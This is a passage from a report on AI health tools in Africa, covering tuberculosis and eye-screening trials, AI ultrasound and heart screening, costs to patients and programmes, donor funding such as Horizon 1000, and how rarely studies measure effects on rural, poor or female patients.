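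*Artificial intelligence for tuberculosis control*, a review, describes a later test on 1,392 adults with symptoms in Lesotho and South Africa, 48% of whom had HIV. When set to detect 90% of tuberculosis cases, version 7 of CAD4TB correctly ruled out the disease in 68% of the people without it. In a similar study in Karachi, Pakistan, where almost no patients had HIV, version 6 detected 93% of cases and ruled out the disease in 69% of the people without it. The comparison is rough because the versions differ, but it gives no sign that HIV makes the software much less useful.

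Earlier tuberculosis may be a bigger problem, because it can leave scars that look like active disease. The radiologist in KwaZulu-Natal saw signs of active tuberculosis in 172 people who had no laboratory confirmation of it. Of these, 64% had had tuberculosis before, compared with 25% of the confirmed patients. The software gave the unconfirmed group a median score of 87, compared with 63 for the confirmed patients. Some of its highest scores therefore probably went to people with old scars, and raising the threshold would not remove them. Such people are common in places with a lot of tuberculosis. In *Evaluating InferVision’s Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) algorithm for Tuberculosis (TB) screening, Lusaka, Zambia* (Somwe, Maimbolwa and colleagues, 2025), 24% of the 1,890 people whose X-rays were analysed reported having had tuberculosis before.

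### From a high score to treatment in KwaZulu-Natal

*Subclinical tuberculosis linkage to care and completion of treatment following community-based screening* (Sifumba, Claassen and colleagues, 2024) followed up patients from the whole Vukuzazi survey, which ran until March 2020. The researchers checked the national treatment register for every patient and interviewed those they could reach by phone between 2021 and 2023.

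| Patients from the survey | Confirmed by a laboratory | Signs on the X-ray only |
|---|---|---|
| Number referred | 174 | 318 |
| Usual place of referral | Nearest clinic | District hospital |
| Started treatment, according to the register | 67% | 9% |
| Number interviewed by phone | 122 | 153 |
| Went to a clinic or hospital, by their own account | 98% | 75% |
| Started treatment, by their own account | 94% | 16% |
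| Completed treatment, by their own account | 93% | 14% |

The true share of confirmed patients who started treatment is probably between 67% and 94%. The phone interviews left out 52 of the 174, including 14 who had died, and people who are easy to reach may also be more likely to take their medicine. But the register probably missed some patients. Researchers had to match people by details such as name and date of birth, and they found treatment records for only 72% of the interviewed patients.

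Even 67% is encouraging for people who mostly felt well when diagnosed, but they had more help than an ordinary programme might give. A nurse brought the results to each patient's home, and the researchers agreed to give the health department the names of confirmed patients who had not reached a clinic within 72 hours.

The low treatment rate among people with only X-ray signs may be partly appropriate, since many may have had old scars and needed no treatment. But a quarter of those interviewed had never gone for the examination that could have shown whether they needed it. Only a doctor could assess them, so they had to go to a hospital 23.5 kilometres by road from the edge of the study area, whereas confirmed patients could use one of six local clinics. The longer trip may have put people off. They may also have been less worried by a suspicious X-ray than they would have been by a positive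 laboratory test.

The survey had no comparison area without screening, so it can't show how many deaths the software prevented. It also reached women more easily than men. Women made up 67% of those X-rayed in the first year, but only half of the confirmed patients.

### Larger programmes and newer trials

Gavi's total of more than 450,000 people for South Africa's 33 mobile clinics is the number screened, not the number treated. If 1% of them had tuberculosis, as in KwaZulu-Natal, that would be about 4,500 people. At the dropout rates in the hypothetical screening, about 1,900 of them would have started treatment, compared with about 4,050 if everyone the software correctly flagged had done so.

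The Swiss Tropical and Public Health Institute (Swiss TPH) led a newer trial that enrolled 20,460 people in Lesotho and South Africa (Swiss TPH, *A high TB burden with a risk of HIV co-infection*). The trial compared X-ray software alone with software plus an on-the-spot blood test for C-reactive protein, a sign of inflammation (Tediosi, 2026, *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology*). The blood test could spare some people with doubtful X-rays an expensive sputum test.

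The researchers assessed the same people both ways and compared how many cases each method found and what it cost. Swiss TPH's *AI-powered X-ray screening proves to be an effective and economical tool* (2026) reports that the software helped find tuberculosis in communities, including among people without typical symptoms. Finding these patients matters because, according to the institute, a quarter of tuberculosis cases worldwide go undiagnosed or unreported. But the researchers did not design the comparison to measure how many of these patients started treatment.

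A trial in Uganda does have treatment as its main outcome. Sung and colleagues took their data from this trial, which covers eight areas around health facilities within 200 kilometres of Kampala. According to *Personnel time requirements for mobile chest X-ray screening for TB*, each area gets two strategies. A mobile X-ray team spends four months visiting the places where staff expect the most undiagnosed tuberculosis, and another four months beside the health facility. The researchers count how many people in the whole area start treatment under each strategy. The result could show whether taking the machine closer to people is worth the extra staff travel.

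The Ugandan screening showed the advantage of collecting samples quickly. The software produced a result in about two minutes, and 90% of the people staff then offered a test gave sputum. Of the 7,219 people with valid test results, 382 tested positive, about one in every 138 people screened.

### An immediate result after eye screening

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels at the back of the eye, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Early treatment can preserve sight, but many patients notice nothing until the damage is advanced. To screen for it, a health worker photographs the eye, and a specialist or AI system uses the image to determine whether the patient needs to see an eye doctor.

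The Rwandan trial RAIDERS tested whether patients are more likely to go for follow-up care if they get their screening result immediately. Between March and July 2021, 823 people with diabetes had AI eye screening at four clinics, and the software flagged 275 of them. The researchers randomly chose 136 of them to get the result on the spot. The other 139 got theirs by text message and phone three to five days later, after a person had graded their photographs.

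Within 30 days of getting the result, 51.5% of the immediate group and 39.6% of the other group had gone to the referral service, a difference of about one person for every eight flagged. This difference was only just statistically significant (P = 0.048) and would have missed the usual cut-off if one fewer person in the immediate group had gone.

*Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) points out that RAIDERS isolated the effect of speed, because AI had selected the patients in both groups. A trained person who graded photographs during the visit could produce the same benefit, but few African clinics have such a person.

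Rural patients in RAIDERS had 79% higher odds of attending than urban ones, after adjustment for other characteristics, and men had twice the odds of women. The result for rural patients is encouraging, but everyone in the trial had already reached a diabetes clinic, and rural people who do that may be unusually determined or have more money for transport. The figures also cover attendance across the whole trial, so they don't show whether an immediate result helped rural people or women more than others.

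A quick result can also be wrong. *Feasibility and acceptance of artificial intelligence-based diabetic retinopathy screening in Rwanda* (Whitestone, Nkurikiye and colleagues, 2024) compared the AI with a qualified human grader at four Rwandan diabetes clinics. The AI flagged 92% of the patients who needed referral and cleared 85% of the others. At those rates, if it flagged a third of patients, as in RAIDERS, about a third of those flagged would not need referral.

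A larger Tanzanian trial, published in 2026, found a bigger effect. It randomised 2,378 people at 24 hospitals, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*. Half received an AI result and face-to-face counselling immediately. The others typically waited two to four weeks for someone at a hospital to read their photographs and phone them, according to the trial's plan, *Artificial intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*.

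Among the people who needed referral, 35.9% of the AI group and 18.2% of the others attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks. Those who went took an average of 10.9 days with AI and 36.9 days without it. Much of the 26-day difference is the wait for a result. The trial can't separate the effect of speed from that of in-person counselling, but AI makes both possible at a busy clinic.

Even with AI, almost two-thirds of the Tanzanian patients who needed an eye doctor did not see one within eight weeks. Transport may explain part of this. In *Barriers to adherence to cervical cancer screening care in Northern Tanzania*, health workers said that women missed follow-up visits because they lived up to 20 kilometres away or couldn't afford the fare. An immediate result doesn't solve either problem, but a programme could give patients a travel voucher along with the result.

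Both eye trials measured attendance as their main outcome, not whether fewer people went blind. Measuring blindness would take years, and the result would depend on what the eye clinics could offer. Tanzania's health ministry, which took part in the research, has nevertheless committed to using AI to screen for diabetic eye disease in several regions.

Before the Tanzanian result was available, Leigh and colleagues combined RAIDERS with five studies from the United States, China and Thailand. Patients were 1.89 times as likely to attend after AI screening, with a 95% interval from 1.18 to 3.03. The researchers rated this evidence low-certainty because the studies differed so much. The largest gains came in two American studies where clinics had previously sent every patient with diabetes to an eye doctor and now sent only those AI flagged. Referring fewer people could also help African patients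 by sparing those with healthy eyes the trip.

### Ultrasound without a specialist

An ultrasound scan can show how far a pregnancy has progressed and whether the baby is head down. The WHO recommends at least one scan before 24 weeks, but services are mostly in urban hospitals, according to *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Fetal Ultrasound in Low-Resource Settings*. Rural facilities often lack a working machine or someone trained to take and interpret the images.

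AI can make ultrasound scans easier to perform as well as to read. In *A mobile-optimized artificial intelligence system for gestational age and fetal malpresentation assessment*, a 2022 study in Zambia and the United States, people with eight hours of training moved a low-cost probe across the woman's abdomen three times vertically and three times horizontally. They didn't have to find the baby's head or measure anything. Offline phone software then estimated how far along the pregnancy was and the baby's position. The researchers trained the software only on scans by specialists and tested whether it also worked on scans by Zambian midwives.

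The estimates were as accurate as standard ultrasound measurements, but the study did not test whether mothers or babies were healthier afterwards. Whether they are depends on what staff can do with the information. If a scan late in pregnancy shows that a baby is lying feet first, the mother may need to give birth in a hospital that can perform a caesarean. She has time to plan, but she still has to get there and pay for the trip. Knowing how far along the pregnancy is helps staff recognise premature labour, which is useful only if they have the drugs and equipment to care for a premature baby.

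Much of the work since 2022 is still about accuracy. *Prospective accuracy study on an artificial intelligence-based ultrasound system* sets out a plan to test a handheld system in Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. Researchers at the sites estimate that between just under half and three-quarters of women there will not have had an ordinary scan, so the tool could reach many who now go without one. But its developers trained it on more than 2 million images from Australia, India and the United Kingdom, not from Africa.

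Zambia is moving closer to routine use of AI ultrasound. *A pilot study to implement artificial intelligence-enabled, point-of-care obstetric ultrasound* (Gazzetta, Matenga and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan to evaluate a pilot of AI scans that estimate the length of pregnancy. The most useful figures on whether diagnosis leads to treatment would be how often a result changed a woman's care and how often she could follow the advice.

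### Heart screening around pregnancy in Nigeria

Peripartum cardiomyopathy is a weakening of the heart that develops late in pregnancy or in the months after birth. Its main symptoms, breathlessness and swollen legs, are easy to mistake for ordinary effects of pregnancy, and doctors often diagnose it late. Nigeria has the highest reported rate in the world, and about half of patients there die after diagnosis, according to *Contextual challenges in implementing artificial intelligence for healthcare in low-resource environments*.

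The SPEC-AI Nigeria trial tested AI that looks for a weak heart in electrical recordings, including those from a digital stethoscope. It randomised 1,232 pregnant women and new mothers at several sites to AI-guided screening or usual care. The trial found a weak heart in 4.1% of the AI-guided group and 2.0% of the usual-care group (P = 0.032), according to *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*. Staff had to screen 47 women to find one more case.

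Detection doubled, but the numbers were small. The groups were about equal in size, so the percentages correspond to roughly 25 women in one group and 12 in the other. Several researchers stood to gain financially from the technology. The US National Institutes of Health and the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, funded the trial.

The trial compared detection, so it doesn't show whether more women survived. Earlier diagnosis looks valuable because the death rate is high, but screening also finds milder cases, and some of those women might have recovered anyway. The trial counted as a case any woman whose heart pumped out less than half the blood in its main chamber with each beat. A woman who tests positive still needs a heart scan to confirm the result, then medicine and follow-up visits. In a country where as many as 40% of people live in poverty, some women will drop out at each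 step.

Like MomConnect and PROMPTS, the trial recruited women who were already receiving maternity care. A community health worker with a digital stethoscope might reach women who are not, if she could also arrange the scan and treatment.

Researchers have since tested AI on standard heart recordings from 1,820 women at 11 sites in Nigeria, the United States, Israel and Pakistan. *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients* found that a refined model performed well in every region, but the share of weak hearts it detected varied between sites.

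## Who pays, and whether patients pay less

People who say AI will make care cheaper may mean that patients will pay less, that clinics and health ministries will pay less, or that a service is free because a donor is covering the cost for now. These savings don't always go together. A phone consultation can save a farmer a bus fare without saving the hospital any money, and a screening programme can cut its own costs while sending more people on trips they pay for themselves.

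### What one visit costs a patient

Suppose a farmer with a fever lives 30 kilometres from the nearest hospital. The farmer can go there, or phone a doctor and buy medicine in the village. If the doctor can't resolve the problem by phone, the farmer still has to go to the hospital. The prices below are invented, but they show which costs a tool can remove. In the last column, a clinic closer to home can do the test the farmer needs.

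| Cost to the patient | Hospital visit | Phone consultation only | Phone consultation, then hospital | Test at a nearby clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return fare | $4.00 | $0 | $4.00 | $1.00 |
| Lost earnings | $3.00 | $0.50 | $3.50 | $1.00 |
| Fees | $2.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 | $2.00 |
| Medicines | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Airtime or data | $0 | $0.50 | $0.50 | $0 |
| Total | $12.00 | $6.00 | $15.00 | $7.00 |

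The phone consultation cuts a patient's bill from $12 to $6 if it is enough, but raises it to $15 if the patient also has to go to hospital. At these prices, phoning first saves patients money on average as long as fewer than two-thirds of callers still have to travel. The callers who pay $15 are likely to be the sickest, because they need a test or treatment unavailable by phone. Software that recognises these patients at the start of the call could send them straight to hospital and save them the extra $3.

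None of the alternatives makes the medicine cheaper. If care and medicines were free, the hospital visit would still cost the farmer $7 and the phone consultation $1. Telemedicine therefore removes a larger share of the patient's costs where someone else already pays for treatment, as Rwanda's public insurance did for Babyl's consultations. A patient who first has to buy the $54 internet phone described earlier would need to replace nine hospital visits with phone consultations, saving $6 each time, to recover its price.

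There is little evidence on whether real patients spend less. The Penda Health trial found lower spending on antibiotics with AI, but antibiotics are only one item on the bill. Studies of what AI screening costs usually count the health system's spending and leave out the patient's. For example, *Resources to implement general population mobile chest x-ray screening for tuberculosis* (Johnson, Isooba and colleagues, 2026) included the cost of giving people their results in Uganda, but not the fares and lost time of people who came back for them.

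AI can also add to a patient's bill. In the Kano study, health workers ordered 42 extra anaemia and urine tests on AI advice, and patients who pay for their own tests would have had to buy these. A correct diagnosis can be expensive too if the patient then has to buy tablets for years, though that may be money well spent.

### What the clinic or programme pays

A language model costs a few cents per consultation, a small part of the cost of running an AI service. This is clearest in tuberculosis screening, where researchers have counted the costs in detail. In *Implementation costs and cost-effectiveness of ultraportable chest X-ray with artificial intelligence*, Garg, John and colleagues (2025) added up the costs of 66 screening camps held in north-east Nigeria in 2022. The camps mainly served nomadic communities and used a battery-powered X-ray machine with qXR, the same software as the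 Ugandan programme.

| Item | Price in the Nigerian study |
|---|---|
| Portable X-ray machine | $75,000 |
| Machine for laboratory tests | $19,500 |
| AI licence, per year | $9,000 |
| Training for the team | $6,287 |
| Internet data, per year | $1,140 |
| Each member of the mobile team, per year | $1,080 |
| Gifts of household goods for people who came, per camp | $181 |
| Cartridge for one laboratory test | $11.33 |

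Garg and colleagues spread the price of the machines over five years and charged the camps only for the time they used them. On that basis, the AI licence came to about $5,100, or 8% of the total cost of $65,704. The gifts cost almost $12,000. The total leaves out maintenance. If repairs to the X-ray machine cost a tenth of its price each year, they would add $7,500.

A fixed-price licence costs less per person when more people are screened. The Nigerian camps screened 5,297 people, so the software cost almost a dollar for each. According to *Can we optimise the TB response amid funding constraints*, the program CAD4TB can read an X-ray for as little as $0.25 in busy programmes. Johnson and colleagues put the full cost of screening one person in Uganda at $4.41, excluding laboratory tests. Most of that cost would have remained even if the software had been free, because it went on staff,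 vehicles and the X-ray machine.

The number of people screened affects these other costs too. The Ugandan teams screened an average of 47 people a day at each site, and the cost per case found depended heavily on this number. If a team costs $200 a day, screening 50 people costs $4 each, but screening 20 in a remote village costs $10 each. A ministry that judges its teams by cost per case will therefore tend to send them to crowded places near towns, unless tuberculosis is much more common in the villages. To narrow the gap between town and country, it has to spend more per rural patient.

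Phones, too, can cost far more than the AI. In September 2026 the Gates Foundation and the mobile operator MTN announced a maternal health programme in Nigeria that combines AI tools with access to phones and mobile connections (Gioino, 2026, *Gates Foundation and MTN launch AI maternal health platform*). It has $25 million to reach 500,000 women by 2030, or $50 per woman. That is close to the price of the cheapest internet phone and more than a thousand times what AI Consult's model cost per patient.

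### Whether the screening is worth its price

The Nigerian study also compared AI with asking people about their symptoms. Everyone at the camps answered questions about cough, fever, night sweats and weight loss, and staff offered everyone an X-ray. The researchers could work out how many tuberculosis cases each method of choosing whom to test would have found.

| Whom staff send for a laboratory test | Tests | Cases found | Total cost | Cost per case |
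|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who have coughed for two weeks or more | 394 | 34 | $40,740 | $1,198 |
| People with any symptom | 906 | 77 | $48,939 | $636 |
| People with an AI score of at least 0.30 | 738 | 81 | $61,424 | $758 |
| People with any symptom or an AI score of at least 0.30 | 1,021 | 85 | $65,704 | $773 |

Garg and colleagues conclude that programmes should explore adopting AI and X-rays. Their case is strong when the alternative is asking only about a long cough, which missed 51 of the 85 patients, but weaker when the alternative is asking about any symptom. Adding X-rays and AI to the question about any symptom found eight more patients, at about $2,100 each. If more symptom-only camps could find patients at $636 each, the same money would pay for finding 26.

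But those extra camps would keep missing people who have tuberculosis without symptoms. Only about 10% of the cases that the AI rule found in Nigeria were in such people. The researchers calculated that AI screening would cost the same per case as the symptom rule if this share were about 30%. In the KwaZulu-Natal survey, 80% of confirmed patients reported none of the four main symptoms, so AI screening would probably have cost less per case there. A health ministry needs to know the share of cases without symptoms in its own population to judge whether the machine is worth $75,000.

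The symptom rule's result is also uncertain. Of the 3,083 people in Nigeria who reported a symptom, only 906 had a laboratory test, mostly because staff couldn't get a sample from the others. Testing everyone might have found more people with tuberculosis, but it would also have cost a lot more.

In Uganda, finding one person with a positive laboratory test cost $1,299 (range $1,134 to $1,488). Screening accounted for about two-thirds of this and laboratory testing for the rest. The cost per case was higher than in Nigeria mainly because tuberculosis was rarer. The Ugandan programme found 5.6 cases per 1,000 people X-rayed, compared with 16 per 1,000 people screened in the Nigerian camps. AI and good management can do little about how common the disease is in an area, but a programme can choose to work where it is more common.

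Some patients who are diagnosed may also never start treatment. In KwaZulu-Natal, the register recorded that about two-thirds did. If the same share of the Ugandan patients started treatment, the programme would have spent roughly $1,950 for each patient who started, before paying for any drugs.

AI looked less economical in a randomised trial in Malawi that Garg and colleagues cite. At a primary health centre, staff used AI-read X-rays to screen patients with symptoms for tuberculosis and offered everyone an HIV test. Patients started treatment sooner and staff found more cases of both diseases, but the programme was not cost-effective within the trial's eight weeks. That is a short time to judge it, because someone cured of tuberculosis benefits for decades and stops infecting others.

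AI can also save money by sparing people an expensive test. Ghana's tuberculosis programme struggles to pay for a laboratory test for everyone with symptoms. Adusi-Poku, Idan and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis of computer aided detection for tuberculosis in Ghana*, studied whether software could choose which of 701 outpatients at 23 facilities to test. They compared the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 51 with local thresholds of 56 and 68. A higher threshold saves money on tests, but this has to be weighed against the cost of treating missed patients who come back sicker and may have infected their families.

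Economic studies of health AI tend to be favourable, but many leave out costs that matter in African clinics. In *Systematic review of cost effectiveness and budget impact of artificial intelligence*, El Arab and Al Moosa (2025) reviewed 19 studies from various health systems. They found that AI often reduced costs, mostly by avoiding unnecessary procedures, but that the studies often underreported infrastructure costs and effects on equity. The savings may therefore be overstated, particularly for rural clinics that have to buy the computers and steady power some hospitals already have.

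How much AI saves also depends on wages. *Assessing the Value for Money of AI-Assisted Technologies for Older Adults* found that savings came mainly from software replacing or supporting human labour, for example in reading images. These savings are smaller where labour is cheap. In Nigeria, the $9,000 licence cost as much as employing eight members of the mobile team. Software that does a radiologist's work is more likely to pay for itself than software that does a clerk's, because radiologists are much better paid and harder to find.

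*Health Economic Considerations for the Implementation of Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* reviewed 18 studies of eye screening and stressed that the results depend on local prices and on how many patients go for follow-up. A study that assumes every flagged patient reaches an eye doctor will greatly overstate the value of a programme like the one in Tanzania, where about a third of them did.

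*Cost-Effectiveness of Linkage Case Management for Hospitalized People With HIV* counted costs to society as well as to the health ministry for a Tanzanian programme that did not use AI. Social workers helped about 250 hospital patients get into HIV care and stay there. The programme cost more than an improved version of ordinary care on both measures, but it improved patients' health and had about a 75% chance of being cost-effective. It is a useful alternative to compare with AI screening because it addresses the step at which screening programmes lose many of their patients.

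### Who keeps a saving

Even if a tool saves money, the patient may not get any of the savings. Suppose a clinical officer follows AI advice not to prescribe an unnecessary drug. The clinic buys the drug for 60 cents and sells it for $1, and the model costs 4 cents to run.

If patients pay for their own drugs, each saves $1. The clinic loses its 40-cent profit and pays 4 cents for the model, so it is 44 cents worse off. The clinic has a financial reason not to use the model, unless better care attracts more patients or it raises its consultation fee. A higher fee would cancel part of the patients' savings.

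If an insurer pays the clinic for each drug, the insurer keeps the $1 and the clinic again loses 44 cents. Patients benefit only if the insurer lowers premiums or covers more services. To encourage clinics to use the tool, the insurer could pay them a few cents more per visit and still save money.

The clinic gains only if it receives a fixed sum per member, however much treatment each one needs. It then saves the 60 cents it would have spent on the drug, minus the 4 cents for the model. But this arrangement also rewards a clinic for withholding drugs that patients need, so an insurer would have to check that the software wasn't encouraging that.

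In a public clinic with free medicines, the ministry saves the 60 cents, or the drug remains available for another patient. Where clinics often run out of medicines, having the drug available may help patients more than a lower price would.

The savings that matter most to rural patients don't appear in the health system's accounts. If a phone consultation or a local test saves a patient a $4 bus trip and a day's work worth $3, the patient gains $7, but neither the clinic nor the insurer receives any of that. A ministry that looks only at its own budget will spend too little on such services. It might prefer software that shortens consultations, even if patients still have to travel just as far.

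### Horizon 1000 in Rwanda

Donors currently cover many of these costs. The best-known example is Horizon 1000, the $50 million programme for 1,000 clinics described earlier. The Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced it in January 2026, about a year after the US government shut down its aid agency (Adegoke, *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa*, 2026). They are contributing "funding, technology, and technical support" (OpenAI, *Horizon 1000*, 2026). The tools are meant to help health workers follow complicated guidelines and spend less time on paperwork.

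Andrew Muhire, an official at Rwanda's health ministry, said the programme would first test the tools in more than 50 clinics, according to an Associated Press report carried by iAfrica. That is about 5% of the target. The same report says the $50 million covers two years. If so, the programme has $25,000 a year for each of the 1,000 clinics.

Rwanda is a relatively cheap place to begin because it has already paid for some of the infrastructure. allAfrica's *Bill Gates in Rwanda to Explore Health, AI Progress* (2026) describes digital record systems that follow patients from the first consultation to discharge, and a separate system for community health workers. A country whose clinics keep paper records would have to buy computers and train staff first, so $50,000 per clinic would not go as far.

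There is little evidence yet of what the money has achieved. Six months after the launch, allAfrica's *What Major Projects Are Funded By Bill Gates in Rwanda?* (2026) still described a pilot and repeated the 2028 target, but did not give the number of clinics using the tools. Neither partner appears to have published a count since. A slow start isn't a failure, since careful testing in 50 clinics would be more useful than a rushed launch in 1,000. OpenAI has promised to learn openly and to judge the programme by whether it improves care, which would require it to publish even disappointing results.

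The partners also contribute different things. Fortune's *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws* (2026) notes that the foundation is working with OpenAI's for-profit subsidiary. The foundation has a similar four-year, $200 million partnership with the AI company Anthropic, covering health, education and economic mobility. According to Quartz (2026), the foundation provides grants and expertise, while Anthropic provides usage credits and help from its technical staff. The credits may cost Anthropic less than their stated value, and they could later win it paying customers.

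### The $1 billion commitment and the cuts in aid

The Gates Foundation pledged in September 2026 to spend at least $1 billion on AI over two years, with roughly 40% going to health care, another 40% to education, 10% to farming and 10% to shared resources such as language data, according to allAfrica's *Gates Foundation Commits U.S.$1 Billion to Help Build and Deliver Equitable AI* (2026). Health care will therefore get about $200 million a year worldwide, which also has to pay for research into new drugs and vaccines. The announcement does not say how much will go to African clinics.

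Bishop reports that Mark Suzman, the foundation's chief executive, expects the total to grow. But a rough calculation supports Suzman's warning that AI cannot make up for cuts in aid. If each of the 1,000 clinics in Horizon 1000 had 20,000 visits a year and saved the 11 cents per visit that AI Consult may have saved at Penda, together they would save $2.2 million a year.

Ordinary aid involves much larger sums. The Global Fund has invested $1.9 billion in Rwanda since 2003, according to its *Rwanda Digital Health Case Study* (2026). In 2024 the partnership had over 222,000 Rwandans on HIV treatment. The investment averages more than $80 million a year, so a cut of a quarter would remove about $20 million, nine times the hypothetical saving from clinics across the continent.

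Foreign aid for health in sub-Saharan Africa fell by roughly a quarter between 2024 and 2025. The harm to a country depends on how much of its health spending came from aid. Where aid paid for 40%, losing a quarter of it removes 10% of all health spending, and the government and households would have to spend about 17% more to replace it. Where aid paid for 8%, the loss is 2% of health spending. The poorest countries tend to depend most on aid, so the cuts can widen gaps between African countries. They can also widen gaps within a country if patients have to start paying for drugs that used to be free.

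Gates (2026) warns in *Read Bill Gates's 2026 annual letter in full* that 12 million more children could die by 2045 if health funding falls by 20%. Global health aid fell by more than 20% in 2025 alone. Because the projection covers two decades, the outcome depends on whether donors restore the money, and Gates says he will spend much of the year urging them to do so.

### When the donor leaves

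A service that a grant makes free will eventually need another funder. OpenAI's announcement of Horizon 1000 does not say who will pay after 2028. At AI Consult's price, model fees for 1,000 clinics with 20,000 visits a year each would be about $800,000 a year, which governments could probably afford between them. Continuing everything the programme now pays for could cost up to $25 million a year. The actual cost will depend on how much training, equipment and technical support the clinics still need.

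The recent US health agreements cover health programmes in general, not AI, but they show how a donor can set terms for handing costs over to a government. The agreement with Kenya, which the country's High Court later struck down, tied five years of US money to a rise in Kenya's own health spending. The schedule gave Kenya time to find the money, but it also committed future funds that might be needed elsewhere, such as for nurses' pay.

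An AI agreement could state the price after the free period, which costs the government will take over and in which year, and whether clinics can switch to another company's model without losing their records. Rwanda's ten-year agreement with Babyl did not keep the company's service running. If a ministry can't afford a tool once the grant ends, private clinics may keep it and charge for it, while the public clinics that poorer patients use go without it.

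## What has been measured about the gap itself

Few studies of AI in African health care have compared its effects on rich and poor, rural and urban, or male and female patients. A tool can improve the average outcome in a trial even if everyone who benefits lives in the capital. To learn whether the gap has changed, researchers have to estimate the effect in each group and compare the estimates.

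Tapera and Mgutshini screened 1,588 records on AI and marginalised groups in sub-Saharan Africa for *Between the hype and harm* (August 2026) and kept 23. Only four were empirical studies. Nine were reviews or commentaries, six were conceptual or ethical papers, and four were policy reports or similar documents. The evidence came mostly from South Africa and Nigeria, with little from Central Africa.

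Fewer than four studies may have measured what a tool did, because Tapera and Mgutshini accepted qualitative as well as quantitative research. The 23 sources include both studies by Asiedu and colleagues described earlier, which mainly recorded what people thought about AI.

A scoping review like this one maps what researchers have written, so it can show that most of the literature consists of expectations, but not whether AI widens or narrows the gap. Tapera and Mgutshini did not grade the quality of their sources. They included only work in English from 2020 to 2025, which rules out the Penda trial and the Tanzanian eye-screening trial, both published in 2026. The search terms printed in the article name the region but no individual countries, so the search could have missed a trial whose summary mentions only Kenya.

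A second scoping review, *Can artificial intelligence revolutionize healthcare in the Global South?* (Hussain, Bresnahan and Zhuang, 2025), covered 24 studies and found four themes: data, costs, business partnerships and regulation. These affect whether a country can adopt AI, not which of its people become healthier, so this review doesn't help answer the question either.

### How rarely trials compare groups

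Researchers have studied phone apps for longer than AI, but those studies also seldom compare social groups. *Consideration of inequalities in effectiveness trials of mHealth applications* (Abdelmalak, Burns and colleagues, 2024) covers 65 randomised trials of apps for diabetes or high blood pressure. Seven tested whether the effect varied by age, gender or ethnicity, with mixed results, and none tested whether it varied by income, education or place of residence. No trial took place in a low-income country. The only African trial, in Ghana, was also the only one to report how many participants lived in urban and rural areas.

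Research on pregnancy services has the same gap. Atuhumuza, Atukunda and colleagues (2026), in *Cost and Cost-Effectiveness of mHealth Interventions to Promote Uptake of Antenatal Care*, found ten studies of the cost of phone-based services, including four from Nigeria, South Africa, Ghana and Malawi. None analysed equity, so a health ministry could learn from them roughly what it costs to save a life, but not whether any of the lives saved were those of poor women. *Digital and Remote Health for Older Adults in Rural or Underserved Settings* likewise found no study that systematically tested whether social factors changed the effect of digital care.

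Many trials don't report basic facts about their participants. *Reporting of health equity considerations in cluster and individually randomized trials* found that, in a sample of randomised trials of all kinds, 76% reported participants' sex. Only 16% of trials that randomised individuals reported where participants lived, compared with 36% of those that randomised groups, such as villages or clinics.

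There are also few African trials of AI to analyse. A count cited in *Beyond the algorithm* found that only four of 86 randomised trials of AI in clinical practice between 2018 and 2023 took place in any low- or middle-income country. *Artificial intelligence in surgical care within low-income and middle-income countries* found 475 studies, of which only five came from low-income countries and only nine were randomised trials. Research on fairness in health AI is mostly American. Of the 20 empirical studies in *Integrating equity, diversity, and inclusion throughout the lifecycle of artificial intelligence*, 19 used US populations and eight considered socioeconomic status.

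None of these reviews identifies an African study that compares an AI tool's effect on the health of richer and poorer patients. This is true of chatbots, telemedicine, decision support and software that reads images. Such a comparison may exist in a trial appendix that reviewers overlooked, but a health ministry could not currently base a decision on it.

### Text messages in Zanzibar and an app in rural Tanzania

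The closest African evidence comes from simpler tools. In 2009 and 2010, a trial in Zanzibar enrolled 2,550 pregnant women at 24 clinics. At half the clinics, women received text messages with health advice and appointment reminders, plus a small airtime voucher to call their midwife. Only 37% owned a phone, but the others could still join and give the number of a husband, relative or friend.

Lund, Rasch and colleagues (2014) report in *Mobile Phone Intervention Reduces Perinatal Mortality in Zanzibar* that 60% of women in the phone group gave birth with a skilled attendant, compared with 47% of the others. But the improvement was statistically significant only among urban women. Their odds of having a skilled attendant were 5.73 times as high with the phone service, according to *Mobile phones as a health communication tool* (2012), which says the intervention "did not reach rural women".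 If urban women were already more likely to have a skilled attendant, as in most African countries, the service probably widened the gap between urban and rural women while raising the overall rate.

The size of that effect is very uncertain, since the 95% interval for urban women runs from 1.51 to 21.81. A significant result in only one group also doesn't prove that the effects differ, because the rural effect could have been real but too small for the trial to detect.

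The trial's results on deaths were different. Stillbirths and deaths in the first week fell from 36 per 1,000 births to 19. Lund and colleagues found no sign that this effect depended on the mother's characteristics, including residence, education and phone ownership. But there were only 69 such deaths. If rural and urban babies were equally at risk, about 40 of the deaths were rural and 29 urban, too few to detect anything but a very large difference between the two groups.

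In a trial in rural Tanzania, community health workers in 32 villages visited pregnant women at home. Researchers randomly assigned each village's workers to use either a smartphone app or paper forms. The app guided workers through health education, danger signs and referrals. According to *Impact of smartphone-assisted prenatal home visits on women's use of facility delivery*, 74% of mothers in the app villages gave birth in a health facility or on the way to one, compared with 63% in the villages using paper forms.

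This shows that a digital tool can help rural women, at least where someone already visits them. The trial included only rural villages, so its results may not apply to towns. The contrast with Zanzibar fits the idea that tools carried by health workers spread benefits more evenly than messages to patients' own phones, but the trials differed in too many ways to prove it.

Other studies compare who receives a service, without measuring health. *Target women* (Ngaruiya, Oti and colleagues, 2019) analysed which residents of Kenyan slums received health text messages, by characteristics such as sex, education and income. Such comparisons can give early warning of a growing gap, but people who receive a message don't necessarily become healthier.

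### Why these comparisons need so many patients

Suppose a trial of 9,000 patients, about the size of the Penda trial, has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failures from 2% to 1%. Half of the patients are poor and half are better off. The researchers also want to know whether the tool helps one group more.

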